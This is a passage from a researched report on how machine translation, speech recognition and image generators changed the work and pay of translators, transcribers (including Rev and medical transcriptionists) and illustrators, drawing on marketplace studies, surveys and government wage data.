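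The vendor adds that agencies don't advertise for freelancers, which makes job ads a poor guide to demand. This is a fair objection to the language-skills results, but it matters less for the employment result, because the study also drew on the American Community Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks people what work they do.

Lightcast's *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* found little change in the number of online ads for translators between 2015 and 2019, the early years of neural translation. In the United States and Canada, the number grew noticeably in 2019. A translator looking for a job that year could still see plenty of vacancies. This doesn't contradict Llanos-Paredes and Frey, who estimated how much faster employment would have grown without machine translation.

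### Fewer jobs at the same price

Records from an online marketplace contain every transaction and its price, so unlike employment figures, they can show whether freelancers lost work, accepted lower rates, or both. Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal (2024) used such records in *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* to study Google's switch to neural translation in 2016 and 2017.

Google's new neural translation system covered only some languages at first, so the researchers could use a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in languages that had the system with the change over the same period in languages that didn't. If, for example, orders fell by 20 percent in the first group and 5 percent in the second, the design would attribute only the extra 15 points to the new system. A recession or a higher platform fee would affect both groups, so its effect would largely cancel out.

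Translation transactions fell, both across the market and for individual translators. The drop was larger for texts with analytical elements than for those with cultural or emotional ones. In their review of the research, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues put the drop for analytical translation at 13 to 20 percent. They also report that translators' earnings fell without any significant change in prices.

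This result fits poorly with the claim that machines reset rates. The translators lost income because they had fewer jobs, without anyone offering them post-editing at a lower rate. Some clients presumably used Google's free translation without hiring anyone to edit it.

Evidence from an online freelance marketplace is not enough to conclude that translators' rates are safe. Clients there generally hire freelancers directly, while the pay cuts that translators describe usually come from agencies, so such a marketplace is one of the less likely places to find a pay reset.

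An average price can also stay the same while the price of each kind of job falls. In the invented example below, clients start with 50 standard jobs at $40 each and 50 creative ones at $60. They then switch 20 of the standard jobs to machines.

| What happens | Standard jobs | Creative jobs | Average price | Total earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before neural translation | 50 at $40 | 50 at $60 | $50.00 | $5,000 |
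| 20 standard jobs disappear | 30 at $40 | 50 at $60 | $52.50 | $4,200 |
| 20 standard jobs disappear and every price falls by 5 percent | 30 at $38 | 50 at $57 | $49.88 | $3,990 |

In the last row, every translator has taken a pay cut, but the average price is almost unchanged. Standard work did disappear faster on the real marketplace, so prices for comparable jobs may have fallen slightly even though the average stayed stable. They probably didn't fall by as much as 40 percent, the typical discount for post-editing in Belgium.

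### After ChatGPT

Language models seem to have hurt online translators more than Google's upgrade did. *AI and Jobs: Has the Inflection Point Arrived?* (2023) compared translators on a freelance platform with similar workers in construction design, before and after ChatGPT's launch. Relative to the designers, the translators' earnings from translation jobs fell by 29.7 percent on average. They also accepted fewer translation jobs, and translation's share of the jobs they took fell by 5.7 percentage points.

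The 29.7 percent figure covers only translators' earnings from translation on that platform. Those who also did other kinds of work, or had clients elsewhere, lost a smaller part of their total income. The estimate also assumes that translators and construction designers would have fared alike without ChatGPT. That assumption is less convincing than it would be for two groups of translators, because a building boom could widen the earnings gap even if AI had no effect.

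Translators' loss is large compared with other freelancers' losses. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* reports that freelancers in occupations exposed to generative AI on one platform got 2 percent fewer contracts and earned 5 percent less. Earnings fell more than contracts, so the average contract must have paid a little less.

*Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) uses contracts from the freelance marketplace Upwork to study how clients choose workers. Siddiq and Zhang converted the text of workers' profiles into numerical form to capture skills and experience that a list of qualifications would miss. They then measured how well the profiles and workers' posted hourly rates each predicted demand from clients. After ChatGPT's release, profiles became less important and rates more important as predictors of demand in job categories more exposed to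 AI.

This evidence covers many occupations and doesn't show that translators' rates fell. But it suggests how rates could come under pressure even where no agency imposes a discount. If clients care less about a translator's twenty years of experience, she has to charge less to compete with newcomers or get fewer jobs. If she kept her rate and lost work, a study of posted rates alone would show no change.

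### Other possible causes

Together, the comparisons are good evidence that machine translation reduced the amount of work for translators. The evidence that it lowered rates relies more on surveys, interviews and the gap between translation and post-editing prices, so other explanations are harder to rule out.

Foreign competition may well account for some of the relative decline in American translators' pay. The Financial Times notes that workers in poorer countries benefited from a boom in online piecework during the 2010s, and a translator in Chicago now competes with people who have the same languages and much lower living costs. But foreign competition does not explain well what happened on the marketplace in 2016 and 2017, because the new competitors would have had to arrive at the same time as Google's upgrade and in the same languages. Those competitors are also exposed to machine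 translation.

Agencies have meanwhile grown larger. ELIS Research describes a growing class of language companies with revenues above 100 million euros. Some buyers have also started ordering from fewer suppliers, according to Slator's *European Translation Survey 2022*. A freelancer who depends on one or two big agencies can't easily turn down their terms. However, most companies in the 2024 survey also reported falling prices, and most of the companies surveyed were small. If agencies cut freelancers' pay simply because they could, the small ones don't seem to have kept the money, which may have gone to their clients or larger rivals.

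The effects of large agencies and machines are also hard to separate. *Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* discusses badly paid post-editing jobs that platforms impose on translators without negotiation, and attributes the harm less to machine translation itself than to the way companies build it into the work. On this view, the same software would have lowered pay less if freelancers had more bargaining power.

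General inflation reduces what a stable rate buys, but it doesn't explain why clients order less translation, or why prices in euros fell in a year when most other prices rose. A weak economy can explain both, and it probably contributed in 2023. But it doesn't explain the difference between languages with and without neural translation, or between places that used Google Translate a lot and places that used it little.

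Pressure on rates is also older than today's AI. Agencies were already taking discounts for repeated text when machine drafts were still poor. In the 2022 edition of the European survey, which closed before ChatGPT existed, 77 percent of freelancers were worried about price pressure. Slow Boring's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* reported that in 2023, after more than five years of competition from neural systems, a machine draft with human correction cost about 40 percent less than ordinary translation.

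This rules out ChatGPT as the origin of the decline, but not machines in general, because the discounts for repeated text came with translation memory, which is also software. In the Huxiu article, Pan Ting says that customers also bring up AI to push prices down, even though it doesn't necessarily work. If this is common, AI can lower rates even for jobs done entirely by people.

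## What happened to pay when transcription became correction?

Many transcribers now correct machine drafts too. Their pay is easier to trace than translators', because one large platform, Rev, has advertised its prices and pay rates for years, and the US government publishes separate figures for medical transcribers.

### From audio minutes to hourly pay

Online platforms mostly pay transcribers by the audio minute, companies that transcribe doctors' dictation tend to pay by the line of text, and hospitals traditionally paid by the hour.

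A rate per audio minute can look better than it is, because a minute of speech takes several minutes to transcribe. *How Long Does It Take to Transcribe an Hour of Audio?* (Nguyen, 2025) gives the usual estimate of three to five hours of work for an hour of clear audio. At $0.45 a minute, for example, an hour of audio pays $27, so someone who spends four hours on it makes $6.75 an hour.

| Rate per audio minute | 2 hours of work per audio hour | 3 hours | 4 hours | 5 hours |
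|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.30 | $9.00 | $6.00 | $4.50 | $3.60 |
| $0.40 | $12.00 | $8.00 | $6.00 | $4.80 |
| $0.45 | $13.50 | $9.00 | $6.75 | $5.40 |
| $1.10 | $33.00 | $22.00 | $16.50 | $13.20 |

Fast workers do better than the usual estimate. Rev's *How Long Does It Take to Transcribe One Hour of Audio* gives an average of two to three hours for professionals. Moore, the Rev freelancer mentioned earlier, needed two hours and told Mother Jones that this brought in $12 to $15 an hour, which fits a rate of 40 to 50 cents per audio minute. But Moore spent a third of the day looking for jobs, so $13.50 per hour of transcribing, the middle of that range, came to only $9 per hour at the computer.

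Like Rev, TranscribeMe pays low rates. It advertises starting pay of $15 to $22 per audio hour, or 25 to 37 cents per audio minute. At four hours of work per audio hour, that is $3.75 to $5.50 per hour worked.

### Rev cuts its lowest rate

Rev charged customers $1 per audio minute for almost a decade and paid transcribers at least 45 cents of it. London Freelance Branch's *Transcribers revolt* quotes a worker who said the vast majority of jobs paid 45 to 50 cents. In November 2019 Rev lowered the minimum to 30 cents. It gave transcribers a day or two of warning on an internal forum and sent no email.

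Rev's founder, Chicola (2019), denied in *The Full Story* that this was a general pay cut. He wrote that the company had lowered pay on the easiest jobs by up to 33 percent and raised it on harder ones by up to 45 percent, leaving the average unchanged. Workers mainly noticed the lower rates. Moore saw many jobs at 31 to 36 cents. Del Valle (2019), in *At Rev, a Pattern of Low Pay and Opaque Policies*, interviewed a mother whose weekly earnings dropped from $230–$250 to about $130.

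Both accounts can be true. Average pay across all jobs can stay the same while it falls for a worker who only takes the easy ones, and Chicola admitted that freelancers had legitimate reasons for avoiding the rest. If a file with bad audio pays 45 percent more but takes five hours instead of three, the worker earns 13 percent less per hour. Rev also relied on an algorithm to judge audio quality. A transcriber quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA* said some of the 30-cent files had terrible audio.

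It is unclear how much machine drafts contributed to the cut. Rev didn't present the new minimum as a discount for correcting drafts, and Chicola said the aim was to get experienced people to take harder jobs. But Rev's freelancers were already editing machine transcripts, and speech recognition generally works best on clear recordings, so lowering the rate most for clear audio has much the same effect as a discount for correcting drafts.

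Chicola credited technology, including the drafts, with raising freelancers' productivity and effective hourly earnings by more than 20 percent over three years. That wouldn't make up for losing a third of the rate, since transcribers would have to work 1.5 times as fast to earn the same per hour. A transcriber who became 20 percent faster and whose rate then fell from 45 to 30 cents would earn 20 percent less per hour than at the start.

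### The customer price doubles

Rev raised its customer price for the first time in March 2020, to $1.25. Rev's *Price Increases & Better Pay Starting March 2020* (2020) told freelancers that work would pay more on average, but that the lowest-paid jobs would pay the same. *Transcription Industry News*, a blog by Rev's competitor Atomic Scribe, records a later increase to $1.50. By December 2025 the price was $1.99, according to Rev's *Human Transcription Services*, and Rev's *Pricing* still listed it in November 2026.

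Pay at the bottom rose much later and by less. In December 2025 Rev advertised 30 cents to $1.10 per minute for transcribers. By July 2026 it had raised the lower end to 40 cents and left the upper end unchanged. Legal transcribers, who correct drafts of depositions and trials, could get 55 cents to $2 or more.

| Date | Customer price per minute | Lowest rate for general transcribers | Lowest rate as a share of the price |
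|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut in November 2019 | $1.00 | $0.45 | 45% |
| After the cut | $1.00 | $0.30 | 30% |
| March 2020 | $1.25 | $0.30 | 24% |
| December 2025 | $1.99 | $0.30 | 15% |
| 2026 | $1.99 | $0.40 | 20% |

The lowest rate has also lost value to inflation. US consumer prices have risen by at least a quarter since late 2019, so 40 cents now buys no more than 32 cents did then. That is slightly more than the minimum right after the cut, but almost 30 percent less than the minimum before it. Over the same period, the customer price rose by up to 60 percent after inflation.

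Workers' pay looks better from a different starting point, but its rise still lags behind that of the customer price. Business Insider's *Controversial transcription startup Rev has raised prices for customers amid criticism* (2020) found that Rev advertised a range of 24 to 90 cents in January 2020. The lower figure conflicts with the 30-cent minimum, perhaps because beginners earned less. From that range, the lower end has risen 67 percent and the upper end 22 percent, while the customer price has risen 99 percent.

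The advertised ranges don't show average pay, because Rev doesn't say how many jobs pay each rate. Del Valle estimated in 2019 that Rev kept roughly half of what customers paid. If workers still received the other half, the typical job would pay about $1 a minute, close to the top of the advertised range, which is possible but unlikely. In a 2024 Glassdoor review, *Not good anymore*, an anonymous transcriber put the usual rate at about 40 cents a minute, including a recent five-cent raise.

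Even the higher minimum may not be a raise for the same work. Rev now includes machine transcripts in its subscriptions, so customers with clear recordings have less reason to order human ones. If the easiest jobs disappear, the lowest advertised rate can rise without anyone earning more for a given file. However, subscribers also save up to 15 percent on human transcription. The full discount would lower the price to $1.69 and raise the 40-cent share to 24 percent.

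Rev's recruitment material allows a rough check on hourly pay. Rev (2024) profiled several freelancers who gave both their monthly earnings and their weekly hours:

- A mother of three in Pennsylvania earned $1,000 to $1,200 a month for 40 to 50 hours a week, or about $4.60 to $6.90 an hour.
- A retired truck driver in Indiana earned $600 to $800 for about 25 hours a week, or $5.50 to $7.40 an hour.
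- A woman in Los Angeles earned about $1,400 for 30 hours a week, or almost $11 an hour.

The freelancers estimated their own hours, and some of the accounts may be years older than the article. But Rev chose these people to attract applicants, and two of the three earned around or below the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, which doesn't apply to independent contractors. Chicola's claim that many skilled transcribers earn $15 an hour or more may also be true. To earn $15, a transcriber would need 50 cents per audio minute if each hour of audio takes two hours of work, or $1 if it takes four.

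### Half pay for correcting medical drafts

Medical transcription became correction work earlier than most other transcription work. Before then, doctors dictated reports, and transcriptionists who knew anatomy, drug names and abbreviations typed them. In the mid-1990s, most of these transcriptionists worked for hospitals or other healthcare organisations and earned an hourly wage with benefits, as a past president of their professional association recalls in 3M Health Information Systems' *Twenty Years of Transcription*.

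The next step was back-end speech recognition, in which software turns the dictation into a draft, a transcriptionist corrects it, and the doctor reviews and signs the result (*Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*). In *MTs Seek a Fair Shake* (Eramo, 2012), the consultant Kathy Nicholls says that software vendors claimed transcriptionists could double their output, and that pay cuts of 50 percent were not uncommon when people moved from typing to editing.

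The evidence on line rates comes mostly from insiders who wrote for or spoke to the trade magazine For The Record. One transcriptionist told Eramo that an Oregon hospital paid her 9 cents for a typed line, the same as nearly two decades earlier, but only 5 cents for an edited one. She said editing now made up 90 percent of her work. Her average rate had therefore fallen 40 percent, to 5.4 cents, with no cut in the typing rate. Another transcriptionist complained in a 2012 letter to the magazine that she got 10 cents a line for typing and 4 for editing. When she asked why, she was told that editing took fewer keystrokes.

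*Let's Do the Math* (Kivi, 2018) gives industry averages of 8 cents for a typed line and 4 cents for an edited one, and reports that one major company had just cut its rates to 7 and 3 cents. *Documentation Integrity in the Age of Speech Recognition* (Chavis, 2020) quotes a director of the professional association who thought an edited line, usually 65 characters, typically paid 50 to 60 percent as much as a typed one.

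| Source | Typed line | Edited line | Discount | Break-even speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eramo, one hospital, 2012 | 9 cents | 5 cents | 44% | 1.8 |
| For The Record, letter, 2012 | 10 cents | 4 cents | 60% | 2.5 |
| Kivi, industry average, 2018 | 8 cents | 4 cents | 50% | 2.0 |
| Kivi, one company after its cut, 2018 | 7 cents | 3 cents | 57% | 2.3 |
| Chavis, typical range, 2020 | – | – | 40–50% | 1.7–2.0 |

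These discounts are similar to or somewhat larger than the 40 percent that Belgian agencies typically take for post-editing translations, and transcriptionists seem to have had more trouble making up the difference. Kivi estimates that a typist is expected to produce 150 lines an hour, which earns $12 at 8 cents a line. Companies reported that editors produced 250 to 350 lines an hour, but the software stopped counting time when no document was open. Counting the time to download recordings and to open and close reports, Kivi estimates that editors manage 200 to 240 lines, which earns $8 to $9.60 an hour at 4 cents a line. To match the typist, they would need 300 lines an hour, which he says editors rarely average, or 400 at 3 cents a line, which he says nobody reaches.

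Kivi was an executive at a company that used only American transcriptionists, and his article attacks competitors who sent work abroad. But other evidence also contradicts the promise of doubled output. A manager at a Florida hospital told Eramo that productivity rose only 25 percent there after speech recognition arrived. At half the rate, hourly pay would have fallen by 37.5 percent. *A systematic review of speech recognition technology in health care* includes a 2003 study by Mohr and colleagues in which speech recognition reduced productivity on endocrinology notes to 87.3 percent of that of ordinary transcription. But the software of 2003 was much worse than later versions.

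The effect also depended on how fast someone typed. A manager at a transcription company told Eramo that slow typists could gain a lot from the drafts, while people who already typed very fast couldn't double their output. A flat 50 percent cut in the rate therefore cost the most productive workers the most. The Florida manager's employer avoided this by paying an hourly wage and the same bonus for typed and edited lines, so hospitals could use speech recognition without halving the rate.

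### Where the hospital jobs went

Many hospital transcriptionists lost their hourly wage before anyone offered them a line rate for editing. In 2013 the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center outsourced its transcription to the speech recognition company Nuance. Its transcriptionists had earned $12 to $22 an hour, and Schaeffer (2015), in *Life on the Low End of the Pay Scale*, reports that they could move to Nuance for 8 cents a line. One woman's pay for two weeks dropped from $1,012 to $330, and Nuance had to top it up to reach the minimum wage. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, $330 is pay for only about 46 hours, so a shortage of work may explain part of the drop.

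Eight cents was the going rate for typing, so the Pittsburgh case shows the effect of outsourcing and a new pay method more than the effect of a lower rate for correcting machine drafts. An instructor told Schaeffer that her hospital had paid her $10 an hour even when the computers crashed or the dictation ran out. A transcriptionist paid by the line earns nothing during those interruptions.

The table shows how far employment and pay fell across the occupation. It draws on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2005* and *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*, and on the same survey for 2020 and 2022. For 2025, it uses the bureau's count as republished in Wagedex's *Medical Transcriptionist Salary*. All the figures exclude the self-employed, and the last column adjusts median pay for consumer prices.

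| May of | Employees | Median yearly pay | In May 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 90,380 | $29,080 | $48,100 |
| 2011 | 76,570 | $33,480 | $47,600 |
| 2020 | 49,530 | $35,270 | $44,200 |
| 2022 | 48,680 | $34,730 | $38,200 |
| 2025 | 41,550 | $40,410 | $40,400 |

Over 20 years, employment of medical transcriptionists fell 54 percent and their real median pay fell 16 percent. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Medical Transcriptionists* puts the 2025 total at about 42,000 jobs, and the median pay of $40,410 is a fifth below the median for all occupations.

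Pay fell, but by much less than insiders remember. The head of a transcription company told Schaeffer that the average salary had dropped from $55,000 to about $35,000 in ten years. But in the bureau's 2005 survey, only the best-paid tenth of employees earned $41,100 or more. She may have been thinking of experienced people or of contractors, whom the survey leaves out.

Pay also diverged by type of employer, which the national median doesn't show. In 2005 hospitals paid an average of $14.55 an hour, and business support companies, the category that includes outsourced transcription, paid $14.31. By 2011 the hospital average had risen to $17.19, slightly ahead of inflation, but the business support average was $14.46, a real cut of 13 percent. Many transcriptionists were moving to half-price editing during this period. In 2025 median annual pay was $46,750 in hospitals and $33,280 in administrative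 and support services, a slightly broader category than business support.

Meanwhile, jobs shifted to employers that paid less. Hospitals employed 44 percent of medical transcriptionists in 2005 and 11 percent in 2025. This shift would have lowered the national median even if hospitals and other employers had not changed what they paid.

None of these figures isolates the effect of speech recognition. Electronic health records let doctors pick diagnoses from a menu instead of dictating them, and companies in India and elsewhere offered cheaper labour. Eramo was told that some employers used Americans to correct drafts until the software had learned a doctor's voice, then sent the work abroad. In those cases, the loss resulted from both the software and cheap foreign labour, and no statistic could attribute it to either one alone.

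Doctors can now also do without a transcriptionist. Some dictate and correct their own text on screen, and newer AI software drafts the note from audio of the visit for the doctor to check. Correction still takes time, but the doctor does it as part of an already salaried job. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review, found that several studies of AI note-taking reported smoother workflows. It also found that ordinary speech recognition had slowed documentation by 16 to 18 percent compared with typing in controlled experiments.

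The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects real-time documentation to reduce demand for transcriptionists further, but forecasts a loss of only 1,900 jobs between 2025 and 2035. Employment fell by about 7,100 in the three years before that, so the Bureau is assuming most of the decline is over.

### A lower rate and a smaller occupation

Rev lowered the rate in an existing pay arrangement, so its transcribers could see the cut as soon as they opened the job board. The change was less visible in hospitals, where an employer could close a whole department. People who lost a $16 hourly job might take work paid by the line elsewhere, retrain as medical coders or stop working. Only those who stayed in transcription would appear in its later wage figures.

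The two cases also differ in what customers would pay. A manager told Schaeffer that medical transcription customers demanded lower prices, which left less money for staff. Rev's customers eventually accepted a price twice as high, but the lowest rate for transcribers didn't return to its old level. Customers' refusal to pay more therefore can't explain why that rate stayed low. Rev attributed its first price increase partly to investment in AI, and without its accounts we can't tell how much of the later increases became profit.

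The number of people willing to do the work may explain it better. Rev had a waiting list of applicants in both 2025 and 2026, and a company with a waiting list has little need to raise pay. The work available to each transcriber may also have shrunk, and a raise of five cents a minute adds little to the income of someone who can't find enough work. The reviewer on Glassdoor remembered hundreds of jobs on the board but by 2024 felt lucky to see 20.

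## What happened to illustrators' fees?

Illustrators have no standard unit of pay like the word or the audio minute, so it is harder to cut pay across the whole trade at once. Cuts are also harder to detect, because fees for different drawings are rarely comparable. Most of the evidence is about lost jobs and income, and only a little is about fees.

### Why there is no standard rate for correction

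An illustrator can charge a day rate, which pays for time, or a project fee, which is a fixed sum for the finished work. The client may also pay separately for the licence to use the image. *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026), a survey by the British design magazine Creative Boom, drew 403 responses, 146 of them from the UK. Of the 342 illustrators who said how they usually price their work, 174 charge a project fee, 96 use a mix of methods, 41 charge by the day and 31 price mainly by licence.

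The median day rate in the UK was £350, and the middle half of the answers lay between £280 and £450. But only 90 people gave a figure, and few illustrators sell their work by the day. The rate is also a poor guide to income because it doesn't account for agents' commission, which one respondent put at 30 percent, or unpaid days between projects.

A translation agency can take 40 percent off any text because it already has a price per word. An art director who wants an illustrator to rework a machine image has no standard rate to discount, and the fee may also include a licence. Suppose an illustrator charges £400 to make a drawing and £400 to license it. If the client supplies an AI draft and pays 40 percent less for the drawing, the total falls by only 20 percent, to £640. If the client also refuses to pay for a licence, on the grounds that the image was partly his to begin with, the illustrator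 gets £240, or 70 percent less. Illustrators and clients have to negotiate both the discount and the licence job by job.

Project fees give illustrators some protection. An illustrator who quotes £700 for two days' work and finishes in one doubles her daily rate. But several respondents complained that clients notice when an experienced illustrator works quickly, and expect to pay less.

### How AI enters a commission

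Some clients now include an AI-generated image in the brief. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026), a 3D artist describes clients who sent AI images that the artist "had to springboard off". Other clients try to do without an artist, then find they need one. Financial News' *Images Created by AI 'Not Great'... Jobs Taken by AI* (2025) describes a freelance graphic designer in Spain who lost work to AI and then got jobs repairing the sloppy parts of clients' AI images. Such repair work is illustrators' closest equivalent to post-editing. Freelancers in several fields complain of low offers for it, but nobody seems to have systematically compared the fees with those for new drawings.

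In the survey by Jiang and colleagues, 33 percent of artists also reported shorter turnaround times, while 65 percent reported no change. *How AI is redistributing creative work* (2026), from Adobe, which sells image generators, includes accounts of pitch deadlines shrinking from weeks to days. A shorter deadline doesn't lower hourly pay if the fee and the hours of work stay the same. But some Japanese creatives say clients ask for both faster work and lower fees, and often require them to use AI tools, according to The Decoder's *One in ten Japanese creatives loses income to generative AI*. Agencies offer translators much the same terms.

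Artists who don't use AI can also end up doing extra unpaid work. One told Jiang and colleagues that they record the process of making most pieces because they fear being falsely accused of using AI. If a £300 drawing takes ten hours and the artist spends another hour documenting it, pay per hour falls from £30 to about £27.

About a third of the artists said their clients or superiors encouraged AI, a third said they discouraged it, and a third said they did neither. One illustrator who works for both publishers and advertisers said the publishers strongly enforced a ban on AI, while the advertisers were less strict. The employers who encouraged AI were mostly companies with staff artists, who aren't paid per image.

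### How many illustrators have lost income?

The answer varies widely with who was asked and how.

| Survey | Respondents | Reported effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | 378 professional visual artists, mostly in North America and Europe | 54% said it had reduced their income |
| Creative Boom | 403 illustrators | About 60% said it had affected their work or income in the past year |
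| Nikkei and the Freelance Association | About 300 Japanese creators | 22% lost income in the past year, 9% gained |
| Freelance League of Japan | 24,991 Japanese creators, 54% of them illustrators | About 12% lost income in the past year |

The 54 percent figure comes from the group most hostile to AI. Jiang, who is also a professional illustrator, recruited 35 participants through a convention and trusted artists, and the other 343 through online communities, starting from his own social network. The researchers checked portfolios or similar evidence for the online recruits, so the respondents are very probably professionals. But 99 percent of them dislike generative AI, and 85 percent never use it in their work. The invitation mentioned effects on the workplace, which the researchers acknowledge may have attracted people with strong negative views. The answers also show only the direction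 of the change, not its size.

Asia Business Daily's *AI Impact* reports that a fifth of the creators in Nikkei's Japanese survey whose income had fallen had lost at least half of their sales. That is between 4 and 5 percent of all respondents. Of those who lost income, 40 percent attributed it to clients replacing orders with AI, and 24 percent to competitors who used it. An illustrator in the survey said that companies had started to make generic icons and simple designs themselves.

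The Freelance League's survey is by far the largest. Automaton's *89% of Japanese artists consider generative AI "a serious threat"* describes its sample and shows that far more respondents fear AI than report losses. The Decoder reports that 9.3 percent lost between 10 and 50 percent of their income and 2.7 percent lost more than half. If nobody else's income had changed, the average loss across all respondents would be between 2 and 7 percent. These two groups account for all of the 12 percent who reported losses, so the survey may not have counted losses of less than a tenth, which could explain part of the gap with Nikkei's 22 percent. The League's sample also includes people who don't draw for a living.

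The two Japanese surveys and the British results can't show what would have happened without AI. Of Creative Boom's respondents, 20 percent said they felt fairly paid, 26 percent said they didn't, and 54 percent said it depended. Among those whose work AI had significantly affected, 16 percent felt fairly paid, compared with 38 percent of those it hadn't affected. AI may have lowered the first group's pay, or illustrators who were already struggling may be more likely to blame it.

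Lost commissions can eventually lower fees as well. One illustrator with more than a decade of experience told the magazine that she had cut her rates because she was desperate for work and nobody would pay £400 or more any longer. Her rates fell without any client proposing a discount for correcting AI images. Any reset is far from general, though, since 42 percent of the respondents had raised their rates within the past year.

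The Daily Cartoonist's *State of Illustration 2025* (2025) summarises another survey, of 1,500 illustrators worldwide, in which median earnings were rising for full-timers in the US and UK but falling for part-timers. Some illustrators who lost work may have dropped out of the full-time group, but the result is hard to reconcile with a collapse of the whole trade.

### Fewer jobs on freelance marketplaces

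Marketplace records, unlike surveys, don't depend on who chooses to respond. In *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) followed about 81,000 freelancers on Upwork from January 2022 to April 2023. They compared people who sold design, image editing and art with people in occupations that image generators barely affected, before and after the release of DALL-E 2 in April 2022 and Midjourney that summer. The Brookings figures of 2 percent fewer contracts and 5 percent lower earnings come from this study, and apply both to the image workers and to writers and editors after the release of ChatGPT.

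These percentages probably understate the loss of work. Hui and colleagues also estimate that writers' chance of starting any job in a given month fell by about 10 percent, and that those who did find work took about 5 percent fewer jobs. Together, those results imply a drop of about 14 percent in jobs, not 2 percent. The discrepancy likely arises because the average freelancer starts a job only once every two or three months. To handle the many months with no new jobs, the researchers used a mathematical scale on which changes don't translate neatly into percentages.

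The losses kept growing over the six to eight months that the data cover, according to the researchers' article for Brookings. For most people, though, the sums were small. The average freelancer earned around $200 a month on the platform, so a 5 percent loss would be $10.

Hui and colleagues found no evidence that high past earnings, client ratings, hourly rates or other signs of quality protected freelancers. Most of their estimates suggest that top freelancers lost more than others, though many of the estimates aren't statistically significant. The Brookings article states the finding more firmly than the paper supports. It suggests that AI lets weaker freelancers produce work close to that of the best, so clients see less reason to pay a premium. Top freelancers may instead have lost jobs because they charged more than others before the image generators arrived and didn't lower their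 prices significantly afterwards. By contrast, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found several studies in which demand fell most for novices, although these cover many occupations and not illustration in particular.

Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, measured demand more directly, by counting the jobs that clients advertised. They used 1.2 million fixed-price posts from another large freelance platform, which they don't name, dated between July 2021 and July 2023. In the eight months after ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding fell 21 percent relative to posts for data entry, audio and video work. After the image generators arrived, posts for image work fell 17 percent relative to the same comparison group (18 percent for graphic design and 16 percent for 3D modelling). They left out translation because tools such as Google Translate had already affected it.

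The 17 percent decline in image work may not describe the platform as a whole. It comes from weekly counts for each of 61 countries, apparently weighted equally regardless of size. In the overall totals, image jobs rose from 27.6 to 30.2 percent of all posts, and the comparison jobs from 12.2 to 13.5 percent. Both shares grew by about a tenth, presumably because writing and coding shrank. The decline in image work may therefore have been milder in the countries with the most jobs. Clients also hire someone for only about a quarter of posts, so some of the lost posts may never have led to paid work.

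In the version published in 2025, Demirci and colleagues add that the remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and paid better. As with translation, the simple jobs seem to have disappeared first. The researchers report no such result for image jobs.

### A market where prices fell and orders multiplied

The clearest fall in illustration prices was on Mihuashi, a Chinese site where customers commission drawings from freelance artists. In October 2022 hackers leaked the model behind NovelAI, a paid service that generates anime-style images. Until then, few people in China had access to image generators. *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium* (Zhang, Yuan and Xiong, 2023) used the leak as a natural experiment, comparing full-length portraits of anime characters, which the leaked model could draw, with wallpapers, which it drew badly.

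Zhang and colleagues report that the average price of the portraits fell by 64 percent, while orders rose by 121 percent and revenue by 56 percent. These figures can't all be right, because 2.21 times as many orders at 36 percent of the price would reduce revenue by 20 percent. The researchers seem to have read changes in logarithms as percentages. Converted properly, their estimates imply that the price fell by 47 percent, orders more than tripled, and revenue rose by 76 percent.

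An artist paid 47 percent less for the same work would have to work 1.9 times as fast to keep her hourly pay, but the work was probably not the same. Most of the growth came from personal orders, such as a portrait for someone's own use, and an influx of small, cheap jobs lowers the average price even if no existing customer pays less. The price of commercial orders fell by only about 9 percent. The prices are also the low end of customers' posted budgets, not what artists received.

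Artists who had registered before the leak completed 97 percent of the orders after it, so the extra orders didn't go to newcomers using AI. Whether the existing artists used AI to keep up is unknown, and the data end in February 2023, less than five months after the leak. The study compares only two kinds of picture, so a sudden fashion for anime portraits would be indistinguishable from an effect of AI.

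### Lost sales at a fixed price

On stock-image sites, which sell ready-made pictures, an artist's price often cannot fall. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large site that charges the same for every image and pays the artist 33 percent. If a customer pays $30 a month for ten images, artists earn about $1 per image. In December 2022 the site began to accept AI images if sellers labelled them, but it did not allow AI images of real brands. The paper therefore compares 1,445 ordinary search terms, such as "tennis ball", with 395 brand names, such as Starbucks.

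The newest estimates are from Goldberg (2026), *Generative AI & Creative Goods*. Total sales rose 82 percent after AI images were allowed in, but sales of images made without AI fell 28 percent. The number of active artists who worked without AI fell 29 percent, and they uploaded 15 percent fewer images. An artist whose sales fall from 100 images a month to 72 earns $28 less, even if the rate stays at $1 an image.

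Sales and the number of artists fell by almost the same proportion, so the average artist who continued without AI sold about as many images as before. The loss came mainly from artists leaving, some of whom may have switched to AI, so a survey of those who remained could easily miss it. The earlier paper found that artists left in much greater proportion, and their output fell much more, for pictures without people. A seller needs a signed release for a recognisable person, which may be harder to get for a generated face.

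A drop in attention can hurt illustrators before any sale. Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, a site where artists post anime and manga drawings. After the launch of a prominent image generator, illustrators who didn't rely on AI got fewer bookmarks from viewers and posted much less. They cut back most on drawings of characters that AI users had posted in large numbers, such as Pokémon. Comic artists were less affected because a comic needs a consistent style from one panel to the next. The study doesn't measure income, but artists whose work is seen by fewer people will probably find fewer buyers.

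### A decline that began before image generators

British visual artists' incomes had fallen sharply before any of these tools could have had much effect. *New Report* (2024), from CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow, presents a survey of 1,451 visual artists, including illustrators, photographers and fine artists. Those whose main occupation was art had a median self-employed income of £12,500 in 2023, which was 47.5 percent lower than in 2010 after inflation.

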